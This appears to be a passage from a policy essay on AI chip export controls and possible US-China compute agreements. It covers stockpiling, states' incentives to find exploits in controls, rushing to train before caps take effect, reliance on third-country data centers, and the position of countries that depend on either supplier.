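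Companies and states have already stockpiled in response to export controls. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of these stacks this year. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also seem to have large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. This stockpiling shows how quickly buyers respond to an approaching deadline. But China never agreed to the controls, so the purchases broke no promise to another state, and it remains a prediction that states would hide chips from an arms agreement.

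Open reserves could provide some of the same insurance while causing less suspicion. Each side could declare a fixed number of unrestricted chips and store them unpowered under both sides' seals. A state could break the seals in an emergency, but its rival would know. This would help a state that wanted to respond to cheating, but not one that hoped to cheat first, so a state's refusal would give its rival some evidence about its intentions.

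### Why wider controls raise the reward for an exploit

States may also look for exploits in the controls while complying with the rules. Nobody has documented a government doing this for an AI agreement, and a government that did would keep it secret. But the incentive is easy to calculate, and it grows with the share of computing power under the controls.

Suppose two states have equal computing power, and enforced rules prevent forbidden work on a share b of each state's chips. One state finds an exploit and frees all its chips, while its rival can use only the remaining 1 − b. If each state's chance of winning a race is proportional to the computing power it can use for forbidden work, the violator wins with probability

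p = 1 / (2 − b)

Adding this to Aarne and Petrie's model, with W = 1.5 and d = 0.1 as before, gives cheating a value of 1.35p and keeping the agreement a value of 1. An exploit is also useful for defense, because if the rival cheats first, a state with its own exploit can free its chips too and restore even odds. The last column shows how much loss this would prevent.

| Share of chips under the controls | Violator's chance of winning | Value of cheating first | Loss avoided if the rival cheats first |
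|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 56 percent | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| 50 percent | 67 percent | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 80 percent | 83 percent | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 1.35 | 0.68 |

A state gains from cheating first only when the controls cover more than about 65 percent of chips. Searching has a defensive benefit at every level of coverage, so even a state that doesn't intend to cheat has a reason to search.

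Suppose a search has a 20 percent chance of success and the state thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival will cheat. At 50 percent coverage, the state would use an exploit only in defence, and the search is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.225, or 0.0045. At full coverage, it would also cheat first, and the search is worth 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.675), or about 0.077. Doubling the coverage makes the search 17 times as valuable. If the agreement were worth $1 trillion to the state, the search would be worth $4.5 billion at 50 percent coverage and about $77 billion at full coverage. With AI systems that find flaws cheaply, the search would be an obvious investment at either level.

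The calculation assumes that the rival can't free its chips before the race is decided. A verification-only agreement allows a faster response, which would reduce every figure in the last two columns.

A state that wants only protection can report a flaw and have it repaired, which costs much less than a race. This is a good reason to reward anyone who reports a flaw.

### Acting before the controls take effect

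An upcoming restriction encourages people to do what it will prevent while they still can. When the United States restricted chipmaking equipment before its partners did, Chinese companies bought lithography machines and other supplies from those partners in the meantime. CoCom largely avoided this problem because its decisions applied to all members at once.

The November rule on rented chips gave buyers little time. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, Commerce released it on the 16th and it took effect on the 19th, although existing data-center operators have 90 days to get licences. On the assumptions used earlier for hidden chips, 100,000 H100s could complete three training runs of 10^26 operations in 90 days. There is no evidence yet that buyers are rushing to finish training runs in that period.

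A mutual cap on training would create a greater temptation because engineers would need years to install the hardware it relies on. If the two governments announced a cap a year in advance, each could use the year to train the models the cap was meant to prevent, and those models would remain after it took effect. *The Closing Window* points out that the weights of leading open models fit in about a terabyte of storage and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. Freezing the largest training runs on the day of the announcement, and relying on inspectors until the hardware is ready, would reduce the rush during installation. But negotiations usually become public before an agreement does, so some of the rush would happen earlier.

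A state that is behind may also hurry to use leverage it expects to lose. China's main leverage is its supply of critical minerals. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which the minerals kept flowing while Washington held off on new technology restrictions. The November rule strained that bargain and left Xi to choose between retaliating immediately and waiting. If the United States finds other suppliers, a threat to withhold minerals will be less effective, so China has reason to use that threat soon. A state with no such leverage might turn to sabotage instead. An attack to prevent a rival's lead is only a prediction, though, while China has already used its minerals in bargaining over chips.

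A state that expects to become stronger has less reason to act early. If Beijing believes that its chipmakers will catch up, it can wait, and Triolo thinks their supply problems could start to ease next year. A temporary American lead is less frightening than a permanent one, so controls are more likely to provoke early action if they seem both effective and lasting.

### The argument that the window is closing

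Governments may also hurry because they fear that later controls won't work. *The Closing Window*, written by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and published in August 2026, describes four ways governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later decided they had to. Chips could spread too widely for anyone to track, training could require so few chips that no one could monitor it, someone could create a catastrophically dangerous model, or political support for restraint could disappear.

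Barnett worries most that some of these changes can't be undone. He classes a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, since its leaders may change their minds, but algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. He cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors also have to watch the far smaller clusters that can run it.

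Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that governments can't contain. Barnett therefore recommends that governments act before there is clear evidence of danger, by tracking chips, developing monitoring devices and keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept future verification. He expects the costs of acting now to be relatively small.

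That may be right for tracking and research, which governments can abandon if they prove unnecessary. It is more doubtful for export controls on equipment. Chinese leaders have treated such controls as a reason to build a separate supply chain, which would make later monitoring harder. The controls have slowed that work, so they may keep production concentrated for some years but make China more determined to end the arrangement. Barnett's ratings of what is reversible are also his own judgments, not measurements.

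According to Rhodium Group, American supporters of tighter controls believe the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing power before AI begins to build its own successors. They want to secure an advantage, whereas Barnett wants to preserve the option of joint restraint. Both arguments lead to early controls on China, and Beijing may not be able to tell which one motivated them.

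### Whether a protected lead makes the leader careless

A leading state that trusts its chip controls may neglect other safeguards. The controls protect its lead in chips, but it can still lose its lead in models through theft. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. It says Chinese models are still only months behind, and that a key reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk says the November rule may encourage Chinese developers to steal more from American companies, which would then need better security.

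In a similar argument about regulation, a Lawfare article rejects both the assumption that denying technology to rivals will keep the United States ahead and the belief that Washington can't regulate AI at home without losing to China. Officials who hold both beliefs will put too much faith in controls abroad and too little in rules at home.

There is little evidence so far that export controls have made American leaders complacent. President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted to stay ahead, not because he thought the lead was safe. In interviews in Washington, Qian found anxiety rather than confidence. Complacency is a more plausible danger under a mutual agreement, where governments might cut inspections after years without a detected violation.

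The opposing view is that a secure lead gives the leader time to be careful. Rhodium Group summarises the argument from Anthropic and others that the United States can safely pace its own development only if China is slowed as well. ChinaTalk estimates that the November rule could add about six months to the American lead in computing power, enough for two or three of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei has proposed. But that estimate depends heavily on enforcement, and the lead in capability would be smaller. The United States would also have to use the time for caution, which no law or agreement now requires.

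A lead might also provide leverage for a deal. During the Cold War, some American officials wanted to ease technology controls in return for Soviet agreement to arms control. Washington's reported exchange of H20 sales for minerals shows that it will trade chip controls, though in that case it wasn't seeking limits on AI. But Washington can't get much by offering chips that Beijing won't let its companies import, like the H200s in Hong Kong. Access to memory or chipmaking tools would be worth more to China, but it would also help China end its dependence.

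Controls can also get in the way of talks. The November restrictions came out days before Trump and Xi met, and China's foreign ministry said the restrictions violated an understanding between the two countries. They did not stop negotiations, and Trump still announced joint guardrails. It is unknown whether the restrictions made Beijing more willing to compromise.

### Countries that depend on either supplier

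Countries without leading chipmakers have to decide whose conditions to accept. Malaysia has profited from both American chips and Chinese customers. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in the state of Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. The November rule threatens that business. It also favours American companies, because buyers headquartered in the United States can avoid the new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia if exporters report the shipments monthly.

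Some effects are already visible. Early in November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. Bankers are reconsidering loans to a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance. Other countries may gain some of the lost business. One Chinese consultant told the Hindustan Times that middlemen might lease computing power in Japan or Kazakhstan.

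Huawei is the obvious alternative supplier, and it has explored markets including Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But it has little to sell them for now. Xu says it can't meet demand even within China and will put Chinese customers first. A buyer would also risk displeasing the United States, because the Trump administration called in May 2025 for worldwide restrictions on the use of Huawei's chips.

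Foreign buyers may have more choice by 2030. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s a year. If it exported 5 percent of them, foreign buyers would get the equivalent of 600,000 to 900,000 H100s a year, all outside American tracking. Countries that resent American conditions might prefer these chips even if they were slower. This is a prediction, but foreign governments are already wary of a bill that would widen American powers over rented computing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

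American allies are also in a difficult position. In the Cold War, trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, yet the members still quarrelled with Washington over what they could sell. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It can also put pressure on them, and has warned South Korea not to supply American military contractors with equipment containing Chinese rare earths.

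An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need help from many of these governments. If inspectors could enter only American and Chinese data centers, either side could rent computing power for a banned project in a third country. The host government might not know what its customer was training, and it would lose valuable business by asking.
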